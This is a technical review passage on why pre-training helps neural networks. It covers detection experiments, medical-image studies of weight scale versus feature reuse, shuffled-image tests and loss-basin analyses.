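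MAE and supervised pre-training used the same ImageNet images and the same backbone, so what the network learned from the images evidently mattered. BEiT is harder to compare because it relied on a second network trained on about 250 million other images. Li and colleagues also broke the detectors' errors down by type. All five initialisations led to similar accuracy in naming objects that the detector had located correctly, but BEiT and MAE missed fewer objects and placed boxes better than supervised pre-training or MoCo v3 did. To fill in hidden patches, a network must represent where things are, so this improvement is what one would expect if the detector reused its features. However, the different kinds of pre-training may also have left weights of different sizes, and Li and colleagues did not test for that.

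Networks trained from scratch can also gain from better training. In 2018, ResNet-101 reached 42.7 AP from random weights. A later baseline trained the same network from scratch in a newer version of Mask R-CNN, with stronger image distortions and 400 epochs of training, and reached 48.9 AP.

### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Training from scratch still works, especially for YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors. In *Ultralytics YOLO26*, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained one version from random weights to 47.0 AP in 600 epochs, and to 47.4 in 500 with a new optimiser. However, they trained the models they released on Objects365, another detection dataset, for 150 epochs, and then on COCO for 40 to 245 epochs, depending on the model's size. When they added their improvements to a small model one at a time, pre-training on Objects365 contributed only 0.3 or 0.4 points, so for this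 detector it mainly shortens training on COCO.

The scale of the starting weights can still ruin training from scratch. *Numbat* (2026), which describes a new software framework, trained a YOLO detector from random weights for 500 epochs. During development, the framework drew the initial weights from a distribution 2.45 times wider than in the standard implementation. In the output layers, which have no normalisation, this made the initial class scores spread about 14 times as widely, and the gradients became too large for the 16-bit numbers in use. Together with other mistakes, this could stop the detector from learning without any error message. One early attempt stayed at about a fifth of the target accuracy for 43 epochs before anyone noticed.

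Very small networks may gain nothing from pre-training. In *Pretraining Helps When Capacity Allows*, Muralidharan, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned detectors on ordinary street images and tested them on infrared images or on a different dataset. The benefit of pre-training varied around zero for backbones with fewer than about 100,000 weights and tended to grow with backbone size above that. Erhan and colleagues had likewise found that pre-training helped networks with large hidden layers and hurt those with small ones.

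Many of the most accurate fast detectors of 2025 and 2026 use transformers and start from heavily pre-trained backbones. One of them, RT-DETRv2-L, has a backbone pre-trained on ImageNet and four million unlabelled images, partly by imitating another network. Huang, Kane and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Real-Time Detection Transformer with Efficient Encoder Design* that the detector's AP fell from 53.4 to 51.6 with ImageNet pre-training alone. Their own design reached 54.3 with only ImageNet pre-training, so a better architecture can make up for a smaller source dataset.

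Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025) believe RF-DETR is the first real-time detector to exceed 60 AP on COCO. It starts from DINOv2, a vision transformer pre-trained without labels on a very large image collection. In a smaller version, replacing an earlier pre-trained backbone with DINOv2 raised AP from 52.3 to 54.3, although the new backbone also had two more layers. They report that the DINOv2 weights help particularly on small datasets, which agrees with the breakdown He and colleagues found. They also lowered the learning rate, partly to preserve what the backbone had learned.

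Huang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Object Detection Meets DINOv3*, went further in this direction with DINOv2's successor. In their largest model, the backbone's learning rate is 500 times lower than that of the other layers, so its features probably change very little. The detector reached 57.8 AP on COCO after 50 epochs, while the YOLO models in their comparison scored at most 55.7 after 300 to 600 epochs. Most of the gain over their previous detector came from medium and large objects, and AP on small objects rose only from 38.8 to 39.2. They attribute this to DINOv3 capturing the overall content of an image better than its fine detail.

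*DINOv3* (2025) reports a still stricter test, in which the backbone stayed frozen and only about 100 million weights in the layers above it were trained on detection. The detector reached 65.6 AP on COCO. Since the backbone was not trained further, it could not have helped by being a good starting point, so its contribution to this score has to come from features it learned before detection training.

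## Retinal photographs and chest X-rays, 2019

He, Girshick and Dollár found that detectors learned faster from ImageNet weights, but their experiment could not show whether the speed came from the features or from the scale of the weights. A few months later, Raghu and colleagues tested the two effects separately on medical images. On large datasets, pre-training hardly changed their networks' final accuracy. It did make the networks learn faster, and part of the speed-up came from the scale of the weights alone.

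### Standard networks and much smaller ones

The main task used about 250,000 photographs of the back of the eye, each 587 pixels square. The networks graded them for diabetic retinopathy, a leading cause of blindness that doctors can treat if they catch it early. The grades run from 1 (no disease) to 5, and a patient with grade 3 or above needs to see a specialist immediately. The AUC measures how well a network separates these patients from those with grades 1 and 2. The other task was recognising the five conditions in the CheXpert X-rays.

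Raghu and colleagues trained two standard networks designed for ImageNet, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3. They also built a family of simple networks called CBR, after the convolution, batch normalisation and rectifier that make up each layer. These have four or five such layers and less than 40% as many weights as ResNet-50.

On the retinal photographs, ResNet-50 reached an AUC of 96.4% from random initialisation and 96.7% from ImageNet weights. CBR-Tiny, the smallest of the simple networks, reached 95.8% either way, so even when trained from scratch it came within a percentage point of the pre-trained ResNet-50. The CBR networks do much worse than ResNet-50 on ImageNet, so ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of performance on these medical tasks.

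On the CheXpert X-rays, pre-training gave no consistent advantage across conditions and networks. The first version of the paper, from February 2019, used a different collection, ChestX-ray14, labeled for 14 conditions, and the DenseNet-121 network. Pre-training raised the AUC for pneumonia from 75.1% to 76.2% but lowered it slightly for an enlarged heart, from 90.8% to 90.1%. The AUC rose most for nodules, from 73.9% to 79.3%, and by about 3 points each for emphysema and hernias. Raghu and colleagues suspected that label errors caused some of these differences, though the gap for nodules was several times the spread between runs.

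### Redrawing the weights with Mean Var

For Mean Var, the statistics-matched starting point, Raghu and colleagues drew each layer's weights from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as that layer's pre-trained weights. The first layer of ResNet-50 has 64 filters, each 7 pixels square with three colour channels, so they replaced its 9,408 weights using only two numbers from pre-training. Across the network's 53 convolutional layers, they reduced about 23 million weights learned from ImageNet to 106 numbers.

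Batch normalisation needs separate treatment because it stores a running mean and variance of the signals, along with a learned scale and shift. The stored values come from ImageNet photographs and are unlikely to suit retinal images. Raghu and colleagues therefore reset the mean and shift to 0 and the variance and scale to 1. Copying the ImageNet values worked worst of the options they tried.

ResNet-50 learned fastest from the exact ImageNet weights and slowest from ordinary random weights, with Mean Var in between. On CheXpert, Mean Var sped up learning for every condition except an enlarged heart. It helped the CBR networks less, probably because they have few layers. This fits the calculation by Kaiming He and colleagues that errors of scale compound with depth.

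Two further tests kept more of the original distribution. In one, the experimenters drew each weight at random from the pre-trained weights, and in the other they shuffled those weights into a random order. Both networks learned about as fast as with Mean Var. Erhan and colleagues had wondered whether the unusual number of extreme values in pre-trained weights did harm when they redrew the weights independently, but here keeping the extreme values made little difference. Any further gain in speed would have to come from relationships among the weights, which all three procedures destroy.

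### How much of the accuracy gain comes from scale

With only 10,000 retinal images, pre-training made a clearer difference to accuracy. ResNet-50 reached 93.3% from random initialisation, 94.4% from Mean Var and 94.8% from ImageNet weights. The figures for larger subsets come from the first version of the paper, so the table below combines two sets of experiments.

| Retinal images | Random | Mean Var | ImageNet weights | Gain from scale | Rest of the gain |
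|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 93.3% | 94.4% | 94.8% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 50,000 | 95.5% | 95.6% | 95.9% | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 100,000 | 96.0% | 96.0% | 96.1% | 0.0 | 0.1 |

At 10,000 images, the mean and variance account for about three quarters of the gain from pre-training (1.1 of 1.5 points). At 50,000, they account for a quarter of a much smaller gain, but results varied by about 0.1 points between runs, so that fraction is unreliable. At 100,000, pre-training added hardly anything.

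The share of the gain due to scale differs on other tasks in the first version. Averaged over the 14 conditions in ChestX-ray14, the AUC was 82.8% from random weights, 83.6% from Mean Var and 84.3% from ImageNet weights, so scale accounts for a little over half of the gain. Raghu and colleagues also pre-trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, and fine-tuned it on the closely related CIFAR-10. With a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, accuracy rose from 73.3% with random weights to 77.4% with Mean Var and 82.6% with pre-trained weights. Scale accounts for 4.1 of the 9.3 points gained, and the rest depended on the arrangement of the weights, as one would expect when source and target share many features. With the full training set, random weights did slightly better than pre-trained weights, at 95.3% against 94.9%.

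The size of the network also matters. Two of the researchers, Raghu and Zhang, report in their 2019 summary, *Understanding Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging*, that pre-training helps ResNet-50 when there are only a few thousand retinal images but makes little difference to the CBR networks. They suggest that ResNet-50 may simply have too many weights for so little data.

### Which layers carry the benefit

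Mean Var did not reproduce the whole speed-up, so Raghu and colleagues checked whether the rest came from particular layers. They divided ResNet-50 into four blocks and used CCA to compare activations before and after training on the retinal task. In Blocks 1 and 2, the activations of the pre-trained network changed less than those of networks that started from random or Mean Var weights. In Blocks 3 and 4, the activations of all three networks changed by similar amounts.

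Two networks fine-tuned from ImageNet weights were also more alike in Block 1 than two networks trained from different random weights, by about 0.2 on the CCA scale. The difference was much smaller in the upper blocks. This is consistent with feature reuse in the lower layers, but Kornblith and colleagues showed that CCA often fails to match corresponding layers. The small difference in the upper blocks is therefore only weak evidence that nothing useful from pre-training remains there.

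Peng, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Medical Image Classification*, found a similar pattern with a variant of CCA. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Features in the first three blocks remained clearly related to the original ones, but those in Block 4 were barely more related to the originals than two sets of random features are to each other.

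In a more direct test, Raghu and colleagues measured how fast a network learns when only some of its layers start with pre-trained weights. They call this weight transfusion. They copied the ImageNet weights up to a chosen layer, gave the layers above random weights, and trained the whole network. Copying the first layer alone gave the largest increase in speed, and each further group of layers added less. With the weights copied up to the end of Block 2, ResNet-50 learned about as fast as with full transfer.

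They repeated this test with Mean Var weights in the upper layers and saw much the same pattern. Every convolutional layer then had the pre-trained scale, whether or not its weights were copied, so the extra speed from copying the lower blocks must have come mostly from how their weights were arranged.

Raghu and colleagues also froze the lower layers and trained only those above. On retinal photographs, frozen ImageNet layers gave much better results than frozen random ones, while on X-rays the gap was much smaller. Because the frozen layers stayed fixed, the retinal result is good evidence that ImageNet features are useful for reading retinal images. However, the random layers had ordinary weights rather than Mean Var ones, so the comparison did not control for scale.

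In these tests, starting the layers above the frozen ones from ImageNet weights rather than random weights made little difference. Yosinski and colleagues had found that accuracy fell when they separated layers that had been trained together, but their source and target were halves of the same dataset. Raghu and colleagues suggest that training on medical images changes the upper layers so much that they learn to work with the lower ones again.

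### Gabor filters without pre-training

The first layer of a network trained on photographs usually contains Gabor filters, which are small patches of stripes that fade towards the edges. A Gabor filter responds most strongly where the image has an edge or stripe of matching width and direction. Up to a constant factor, its weight at position (x, y) is

G(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πf(x cos θ + y sin θ))

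The exponential makes a round patch whose size depends on σ, and the cosine fills it with stripes. The angle θ sets their direction, and f sets their spacing. When f is 0.1, the stripes repeat every ten pixels.

Networks trained from scratch on ImageNet develop Gabor filters early. Raghu and colleagues trained networks from scratch on retinal photographs or chest X-rays, and these did not develop such filters, even though they reached similar accuracy to the pre-trained networks. Gabor filters are therefore not necessary for these tasks, but they might still make learning faster.

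Raghu and colleagues used a formula to generate Gabor filters with various widths, spacings and directions. They scaled them all by one factor to match the magnitude of the filters learned from ImageNet, then used them as the first layer. These synthetic filters sped up training about as much as the pre-trained first layer did. The benefit therefore depended on having suitable patterns, which did not have to come from training on photographs. This supports a role for features, but it also fits a broad version of the initialisation account, because researchers can construct such a starting point without pre-training.

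It is less clear which property of the stripes matters. Neighbouring weights in a Gabor filter tend to be similar, whereas Mean Var draws each weight independently. *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters* (2022) reports that in most filters from newer convolutional networks, neighbouring weights are correlated and the largest weights lie near the centre. Random filters drawn with a similar structure, without using a pre-trained network, worked much better than those from earlier initialisation methods. Some of what Mean Var destroys may therefore be a general smoothness that random filters can also have, rather than detectors for particular edges.

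### Why large networks change so little

Large networks change little in training even when they start from random weights, so an unchanged layer is weak evidence of feature reuse. In the large networks that Raghu and colleagues trained from scratch, the first-layer filters still looked like the random noise they started as. One conference reviewer of their paper could not see a clear relation between size and change in the plots, because the CBR networks had nearly the same values despite differing in size. The reviewer later accepted the researchers' answer.

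Independent evidence suggests that many layers in large networks are nearly unused. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, trained networks from random weights, then reset one block of layers at a time to its original random values without retraining. Resetting a block in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet raised the network's error from 34.7% to 38.5% on average. In the deeper ResNet-152, the error rose only from 31.7% to 32.4%.

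One reason is that a wide network can change its output a great deal through many tiny adjustments. Suppose that the output is the sum of contributions from m hidden units, multiplied by 1/√m to keep it at a reasonable size. If training shifts each contribution by δ in the useful direction, the output changes by

m · δ / √m = √m · δ

Changing the output by 1 requires each contribution to shift by 0.1 with 100 units, but only by 0.01 with 10,000. A network with many units can therefore learn its task while every weight stays close to its starting value.

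In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018), Chizat, Oyallon and Bach call this lazy training and show that it depends on scaling, not just size. If the sum is multiplied by 1/m instead, the necessary shift does not shrink as the network grows. Larger starting weights can also make training lazier, provided that the initial output does not grow with them. The scale that Mean Var preserves may therefore affect how far a network moves as well as how fast it learns. Chizat and colleagues also found that standard convolutional networks performed worse when forced into this regime, so lazy training probably does not fully explain why a medical classifier is accurate.

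The CCA results for Blocks 1 and 2 are still evidence of feature reuse, because the pre-trained network changed less in those blocks than the two networks that started without learned features.

### Keeping the lower layers and shrinking the rest

If most of the benefit lies in the lower layers, the upper ones can be designed differently from those in the original network. Raghu and colleagues kept the ImageNet weights up to the end of Block 2 in ResNet-50, halved the number of channels in Blocks 3 and 4, and gave those blocks random weights. A layer with half as many input and output channels has a quarter as many weights. This slimmed network learned as fast and became as accurate as the full network with all its pre-trained weights. It learned much more slowly without any pre-trained weights.

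Peng and colleagues tested this approach on three other tasks, choosing where to begin the slimming for each one. They also tried removing the upper layers altogether. The AUCs were as follows.

| Task | Full transfer | Slimmed upper layers | Upper layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in chest X-rays | 84.9% | 85.6% | 86.1% |
| Dividing cells under the microscope | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.8% |
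| Blood clots in lung CT scans | 82.1% | 84.9% | 85.4% |

On the first two tasks, slimming reduced ResNet-50 from 23.5 to 12.9 million weights, and removing the upper layers left 8.6 million or fewer. The third task used a larger, three-dimensional network pre-trained on videos. Several of the differences are no larger than the variation across three runs, so the main result is that the smaller networks did no worse than the full ones. These tasks therefore needed fewer pre-trained layers than full transfer provides. Because all three approaches started from pre-trained weights, the comparison cannot show how much scale contributed.

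### One set of training settings for every network

Raghu and colleagues did not tune the training settings for each network, so it is somewhat uncertain how much Mean Var improves on a good random start. For the retinal images, the first version of the paper reports a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of eight images. The networks were trained with Adam, whose step size depends little on the size of the gradient, so each step changes small weights proportionally more. Redrawing the weights at a different scale is therefore partly a change of learning rate, and a better learning rate for the random network might have closed some of the gap.

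The choice of random initialisation may also have affected the results. In the first version of the paper, Raghu and colleagues describe standard initialisation by the Xavier rule, which draws weights with variance 2/(n + n′) for a layer with n inputs and n′ outputs. When n and n′ are equal, the variance is 1/n, half of what Kaiming initialisation gives. They did not report whether Mean Var also speeds up training compared with Kaiming initialisation.

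Another reviewer objected that the study covered only classification and mostly large datasets, although many medical projects have only a few hundred or a few thousand images. *From Natural Images to Medical Scans* (2026) reports that matched statistics do not reproduce the benefit of pre-training when the task is generating medical images.

The most secure result in *Transfusion* is that, with the same settings, a network given only the scale of the pre-trained weights learned faster than one with ordinary random weights, but more slowly than one with the exact weights. On large datasets, pre-training the networks in the study raised final accuracy only slightly, although detection of a few X-ray findings improved by several points. The experiments do not rule out larger gains with other architectures or better pre-training, and two groups tested these possibilities in 2021.

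### Sixteen architectures on chest X-rays

Ke, Ellsworth and colleagues (2021), in *CheXtransfer*, trained 16 convolutional networks on CheXpert, each with and without ImageNet weights. Pre-training helped 12 of the networks and raised the average AUC by about 1.5 points, which was statistically significant. ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 were among the four that did not benefit, which agrees with the 2019 results for the standard networks that both groups tested. The lack of a gain in 2019 was partly due to the choice of networks.

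The smaller networks tended to gain most. MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, has only 2.2 million weights and gained 4.0 points. ResNet-101 has 45 million and gained 1.3, while the similarly large Inception-v4 lost 0.2. The small CBR networks gained almost nothing on retinal images, but they have many fewer layers than MobileNetV2, which is small because its layers are thin. Pre-training may help MobileNetV2 because a deep, thin network is hard to train from random weights.

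The spread of the scores supports this interpretation. Without pre-training, the AUC ranged from 81.4% for MobileNetV2 to 86.6% for Inception-v3. With pre-training, all 16 networks scored between 85.3% and 86.6%. Pre-training therefore mainly helped the networks that did badly without it. Better features could explain this, but so could better-scaled weights. Ke and colleagues did not test Mean Var or any similar control to separate the two.

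They also trained each network for only three passes through the data, or about 42,000 steps, with a constant learning rate. In the object-detection experiments, the advantage of pre-training had looked larger after short training than after a longer run, so some of the 1.5 points may reflect faster learning rather than higher final accuracy. The gain is still useful to anyone limited to a short run, but it doesn't show what accuracy the networks would eventually reach.

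Ke and colleagues did confirm that performance on ImageNet does little to predict performance on X-rays. Across the 16 networks, the rank correlation between the two was close to zero, with or without pre-training. They also cut the last blocks from four pre-trained networks, which made the networks 3.25 times smaller on average with no significant loss in performance. This agrees with the finding that most of the benefit comes from the lower layers.

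### Pre-training on 300 million images

In *Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging*, Mustafa, Loh and colleagues (2021) pre-trained networks with up to 380 million weights on datasets of up to 300 million images. They tuned the training settings for each network on each task. Their baseline was an ordinary ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet, so they measured the benefit of better pre-training, not the benefit of pre-training over random initialisation.

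| Network | Source images | Skin conditions (accuracy) | Chest X-rays (AUC) | Mammograms (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 baseline | 1.3 million | 58.7% | 76.2% | 85.9% |
| Largest network | 1.3 million | 62.0% | 76.9% | 86.8% |
| Largest network | 300 million | 64.0% | 77.4% | 87.1% |

More than half of each gain came from the larger network and its different normalisation layers. The extra source images added 2.0 points on skin conditions and 0.5 or less on the other two tasks. This difference may arise because skin photographs look more like the source images than X-rays do, though accuracy and AUC are not directly comparable. Pre-training on 14 million images gave almost the same results as pre-training on 300 million.

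The benefits were larger when measured by the amount of training data needed. The largest network matched the baseline's performance with 62% of the training data for mammograms, 41% for chest X-rays and 30% for skin conditions. It also did better on images from other hospitals and countries. For example, the AUC on chest X-rays from a different hospital rose from 75.0% to 76.9%.

Mustafa and colleagues found signs that the larger sources had produced more useful features in the upper layers. In their larger skin-image networks, deep features stayed closer to their pre-trained state, by CKA, when the source had 14 million or 300 million images rather than 1.3 million. In the mammogram networks, pre-training on more images led to smaller changes in the later layers and larger ones in the earlier layers. In the 2019 ImageNet results, by contrast, the pre-trained upper layers had offered little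 advantage. Network size cannot explain differences between sources within the same architecture, but the scale of the weights might. Networks pre-trained on different sources can have weights of different sizes, and Mustafa and colleagues did not test a statistics-matched version.

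## Shuffled images and the shape of the loss, 2020

Raghu and colleagues had scrambled the pre-trained weights and trained on unaltered medical images. A year later, in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur and colleagues kept the ImageNet weights intact and scrambled the target images instead, which removed the patterns the networks had learned from photographs. Pre-training still made the networks learn faster. Neyshabur and colleagues also tested which of the trained networks lay in the same basin of the loss.

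### Targets that look less and less like photographs

The targets were the CheXpert X-rays and three parts of DomainNet, a collection of images of 345 kinds of object. The three parts contain photographs, clip art, and quick drawings that people made for an online game. Neyshabur and colleagues trained on 50,000 images from each target, so dataset size could not explain differences between the tasks.

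The experiments used a ResNet-50 without batch normalisation, with random initial weights set by Fixup, a rule that makes such a network trainable. Without normalisation layers to rescale the signals, the size of the weights probably matters more than in a standard ResNet-50.

Pre-training improved final performance and sped up training on all four targets. On clip art, the fine-tuned network classified 74.3% of test images correctly, compared with 57.9% for the one trained from scratch. The gain was largest on photographs, as feature reuse predicts, but X-rays and quick drawings also benefited. To find out how much of the benefit depended on visual patterns, the researchers removed the patterns step by step.

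### Cutting the images into blocks

Neyshabur and colleagues cut each image, 224 pixels square, into equal square blocks and shuffled them. Blocks 28 pixels wide give 64 pieces, which can still show parts of an object. Blocks 8 pixels wide give 784 pieces, which show little more than edges and textures. When the blocks are single pixels, only the collection of colours remains. In a last variant, they shuffled the red, green and blue values separately, which destroyed the colours too.

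Final accuracy fell for both kinds of network as the blocks got smaller. The table gives the advantage of pre-training as a percentage of the pre-trained network's accuracy, so if the pre-trained network reaches 60% and the other 45%, the advantage is 15/60, or 25%. The figures come from the first version of the paper by Neyshabur and colleagues.

| Block size in pixels | Photographs | Clip art | Quick drawings |
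|---|---|---|---|
| 224 (not shuffled) | 42% | 40% | 22% |
| 56 | 52% | 49% | 26% |
| 28 | 52% | 46% | 25% |
| 14 | 45% | 38% | 24% |
| 8 | 34% | 33% | 23% |
| 4 | 12% | 22% | 23% |
| 2 | 3% | 23% | 30% |
| 1 | 9% | 22% | 69% |
| 1, colour values mixed | 16% | 33% | 91% |

On photographs, the advantage was as large with 14-pixel blocks as with whole images but almost disappeared with 2-pixel blocks. The gain in accuracy therefore seems to depend mostly on small patterns such as edges and textures, not on the layout of whole objects. This agrees with the evidence from medical images that most of the benefit comes from the lower layers.

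The unshuffled row overstates the usual advantage, because the researchers turned off random cropping and flipping for these runs. The clip-art accuracies given above, 74.3% and 57.9%, correspond to an advantage of 22%, compared with 40% in the table. Cropping and flipping make a dataset more varied, which probably helps a network that starts with no features more than one that already has them.

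For quick drawings, by contrast, the advantage stayed near 23% until the blocks were very small, then rose to 69% and 91%. These two figures are hard to interpret. A drawing is lines on a blank background, so shuffling the pixels leaves little except the amount of ink, and neither network can have been very accurate. When accuracy is low, a small lead looks large as a percentage. The randomly initialised network may also have failed to train on such images.

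The effect on speed was clearer. As the blocks shrank, training accuracy averaged over the whole run stayed fairly stable for pre-trained networks but fell sharply for randomly initialised ones. The researchers concluded that the gain in speed does not depend on feature reuse.

That conclusion needs qualifying because the measure uses only training images. Test accuracy was falling, so the pre-trained networks must increasingly have been memorising the shuffled images. The experiment shows that pre-trained weights make it easier to fit 50,000 images that have hardly any structure in common, but it doesn't show whether the same property speeds up learning on ordinary X-rays.

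Shuffling the images also leaves all of the network's features in place. A filter that responds to a certain colour, for instance, could still be useful when the pixels are out of order. But colour filters are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the advantage in accuracy grew when the colour values were mixed as well.

### Statistics of the images and statistics of the weights

Neyshabur and colleagues attribute the remaining benefit to "low-level statistics" of the data, meaning the distribution of pixel values. These are different from the statistics of the weights, which Mean Var preserves.

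Suppose the first layer has adapted to the range of brightness in photographs, so that it passes on signals of a convenient size. This benefit would come from the statistics of the data, and it would extend to any images with a similar range, shuffled or not. If instead the weights in every layer merely have a suitable size, they should help with a much wider range of images, including some with quite different pixel values.

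The shuffling experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities. One test would be to also change the pixel values, for example by inverting the brightness, and see whether the gain in speed disappears. Another would be to train a Mean Var network on the shuffled images and see how much of the gain it reproduces. Neyshabur and colleagues reported neither test.

### Straight lines between trained networks

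The second half of the study concerns where training ends. One can treat all the weights of a network as a single point θ in a space with one dimension per weight. Given two trained networks θ₁ and θ₂, the experimenter builds a series of new networks on the straight line between them,

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂

where λ runs from 0 to 1, and tests each one without further training. At λ = 0.5, every weight is the average of the two originals.

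Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, define the error barrier as the highest error on the line minus the average error of the two ends:

barrier = max E(θ(λ)) − ½ · (E(θ₁) + E(θ₂))

If the two networks have errors of 20% and 22% and the worst mixture has an error of 60%, the barrier is 39 points. When the barrier is close to zero, the two networks share a basin. The barrier can also be defined using loss instead of error.

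Neyshabur and colleagues found no barrier between two networks fine-tuned from the same ImageNet weights, whether the target was photographs, quick drawings or X-rays. Some mixtures of the two networks' weights did slightly better than either network. The researchers also defined a basin more strictly, as a region that contains the straight line between any two of its points, with nearly constant loss inside and higher loss just beyond its edge. For a pair fine-tuned on photographs, test error in the region averaged 21.1%, with an average deviation of at most 0.4 points.

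Two networks trained from scratch had a clear barrier between them. Different random starting weights could explain this, so Neyshabur and colleagues also trained pairs from identical random weights. The barriers between these pairs were slightly smaller but still large. A shared starting point is therefore not enough to prevent a barrier.

Accuracy did not drop along the straight line between the weights of two networks fine-tuned from pre-trained weights, even when their target data differed. The three parts of DomainNet have the same 345 classes, so a network fine-tuned on clip art can also classify photographs. When the researchers interpolated between its weights and those of a network fine-tuned on photographs, accuracy rose in the middle of the line.

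### What a barrier says about features

There can be a barrier between two networks that have learned the same features, because the order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. For example, two networks might each have a layer with two inputs and two units. In one network the units have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and in the other they have the same weights in the opposite order. If the next layer is reordered to match, both networks compute the same function. But averaging the two networks gives both units the weights (0.5, 0.5), which loses the distinction between the inputs.

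To deal with this, researchers reorder the units of one network to match the other before drawing the line between them (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026, *BUMP*). For very wide networks trained from different random weights, reordering can remove the barrier almost completely. At ordinary widths, Kiss and colleagues still found large barriers in the small ResNet they tested.

Reordering units does not seem to explain why networks separate when they start from identical random weights. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, made two copies of a randomly initialised ResNet, changed a single weight in one, and trained both on the same images in the same order. A barrier still formed between them. In tests with slightly larger changes, reordering the units did not lower the barrier, which suggests the copies had learned to compute different things. The same change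 made only 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect, and pre-trained networks could withstand changes orders of magnitude larger.

### Similar features and nearby weights

Neyshabur and colleagues used CKA to check whether networks in the same basin also had similar features. For ResNet-50 on the chest X-rays, the scores were as follows.

| Networks compared | First layer | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
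|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned and original pre-trained | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Two fine-tuned | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Fine-tuned and from scratch | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 | 0.08 |
| Two from scratch | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 | 0.04 |

The similarity between the fine-tuned network and the pre-trained original fell steadily from the first layer to Block 4, which fits the other evidence that features survive mainly in the lower layers. Two fine-tuned networks were more similar to each other than either was to the original, so fine-tuning must have changed them in partly the same way. On clip art, similarity scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.43 for two fine-tuned networks and were all below 0.01 for two networks trained from scratch. Neyshabur and colleagues report the same pattern for photographs but give no scores.

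The scores near zero are suspicious because similar images produce similar activations in almost any first layer, as Cui and colleagues showed. Two networks trained on the same X-rays should not score 0.002. The low scores may come from how Neyshabur and colleagues computed CKA, so the ranking of the pairs is more informative than the scores.

The distances between weights do not depend on CKA. The measure here is the ordinary straight-line distance in weight space.

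| Target | Two fine-tuned | Two from scratch | Fine-tuned and original pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 200 | 255 | 237 |
| Photographs | 193 | 815 | 165 |
| Clip art | 178 | 822 | 157 |
| Quick drawings | 219 | 777 | 195 |

On photographs, two networks trained from scratch were about four times as far apart as two fine-tuned ones. On X-rays the difference was much smaller. Learning rates may account for some of this. Networks trained from scratch on DomainNet did best with a learning rate five times higher than the best rate for fine-tuning, and larger steps can carry the weights farther.

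The distances also show that separate fine-tuning runs made some of the same changes. Each network fine-tuned on photographs ended about 165 from the pre-trained weights. If two runs had moved in unrelated directions, they would have ended about 233 apart, by Pythagoras' theorem (√(165² + 165²)). The actual distance was 193. For X-rays, the same calculation gives about 336, but the actual distance was 200.

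A comparison of the networks' mistakes gives weaker evidence. Only one of two fine-tuned networks was right on 1,203 clip art images, compared with 1,631 for two networks trained from scratch. But the networks trained from scratch made many more mistakes. Each fine-tuned network shared about 84% of its mistakes with the other, compared with about 87% for the pair trained from scratch, so the fine-tuned networks were not unusually consistent by this measure.

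### Why a shared basin fits both explanations

Two networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights start with the same full set of edge and texture detectors. If neither moves far from those weights, they will share both a basin and these features. Finding them in one basin therefore cannot show whether they are accurate because of the region they started in, as in the initialisation account, or because of the features they kept, as in the feature reuse hypothesis.

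The basin can also be fixed early in training, when a network has learned only some of its eventual features. Frankle and colleagues trained a network for a while, made two copies, and finished training them separately. For the copies to end up in the same basin, a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 needed only the first 3% of training to be shared, and ResNet-50 on ImageNet needed 20%. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) reproduces the effect of early shared training with a ResNet-20.

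The benefit of pre-training cannot depend on the particular basin either. Reordering the units of a pre-trained network moves it to a different point in weight space without changing the function it computes. Fine-tuning from there would be just as fast and give an equally good network, though probably in another basin. The benefit must therefore come from something that reordering leaves unchanged, such as the features, the scale of the weights, or the smoothness of the surrounding loss.

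### Starting from earlier checkpoints

Neyshabur and colleagues came closer to separating the two kinds of benefit by varying the length of pre-training. They fine-tuned the network from checkpoints saved at different epochs of ImageNet training. The gain in speed began to level off at about epoch 10 on all three DomainNet targets. Final accuracy also levelled off at about epoch 10 on quick drawings, but it kept improving until about epoch 60 on photographs and clip art.

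Speed and final accuracy therefore depend on different things that a network acquires during pre-training, or at least on different amounts of the same things. Simple features such as Gabor filters also appear early and can speed up learning, so the gain in speed may not come from the scale of the weights alone. A network at epoch 10 may well have good edge detectors, which could be most of what quick drawings require, while photographs benefit from more complex features that take longer to learn.

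ImageNet accuracy did not reliably indicate the best checkpoint for fine-tuning. It jumped at epochs 30 and 60, when the researchers cut the learning rate, but fine-tuning from epoch 29, 30 or 31 gave similar results. The gains on photographs and clip art had come earlier, while ImageNet accuracy was flat.

In language models, a later checkpoint can be worse for fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, to follow instructions. The checkpoint pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) did over 2% worse on several standard tests than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion, although it had been better before fine-tuning. In smaller models, they found that adding random noise of a given size to the weights did more damage the longer the model had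 been pre-trained. So a network can learn more and still become a more fragile starting point. The researchers did not see the effect in a model with 7 billion weights pre-trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

### Averaging fine-tuned networks

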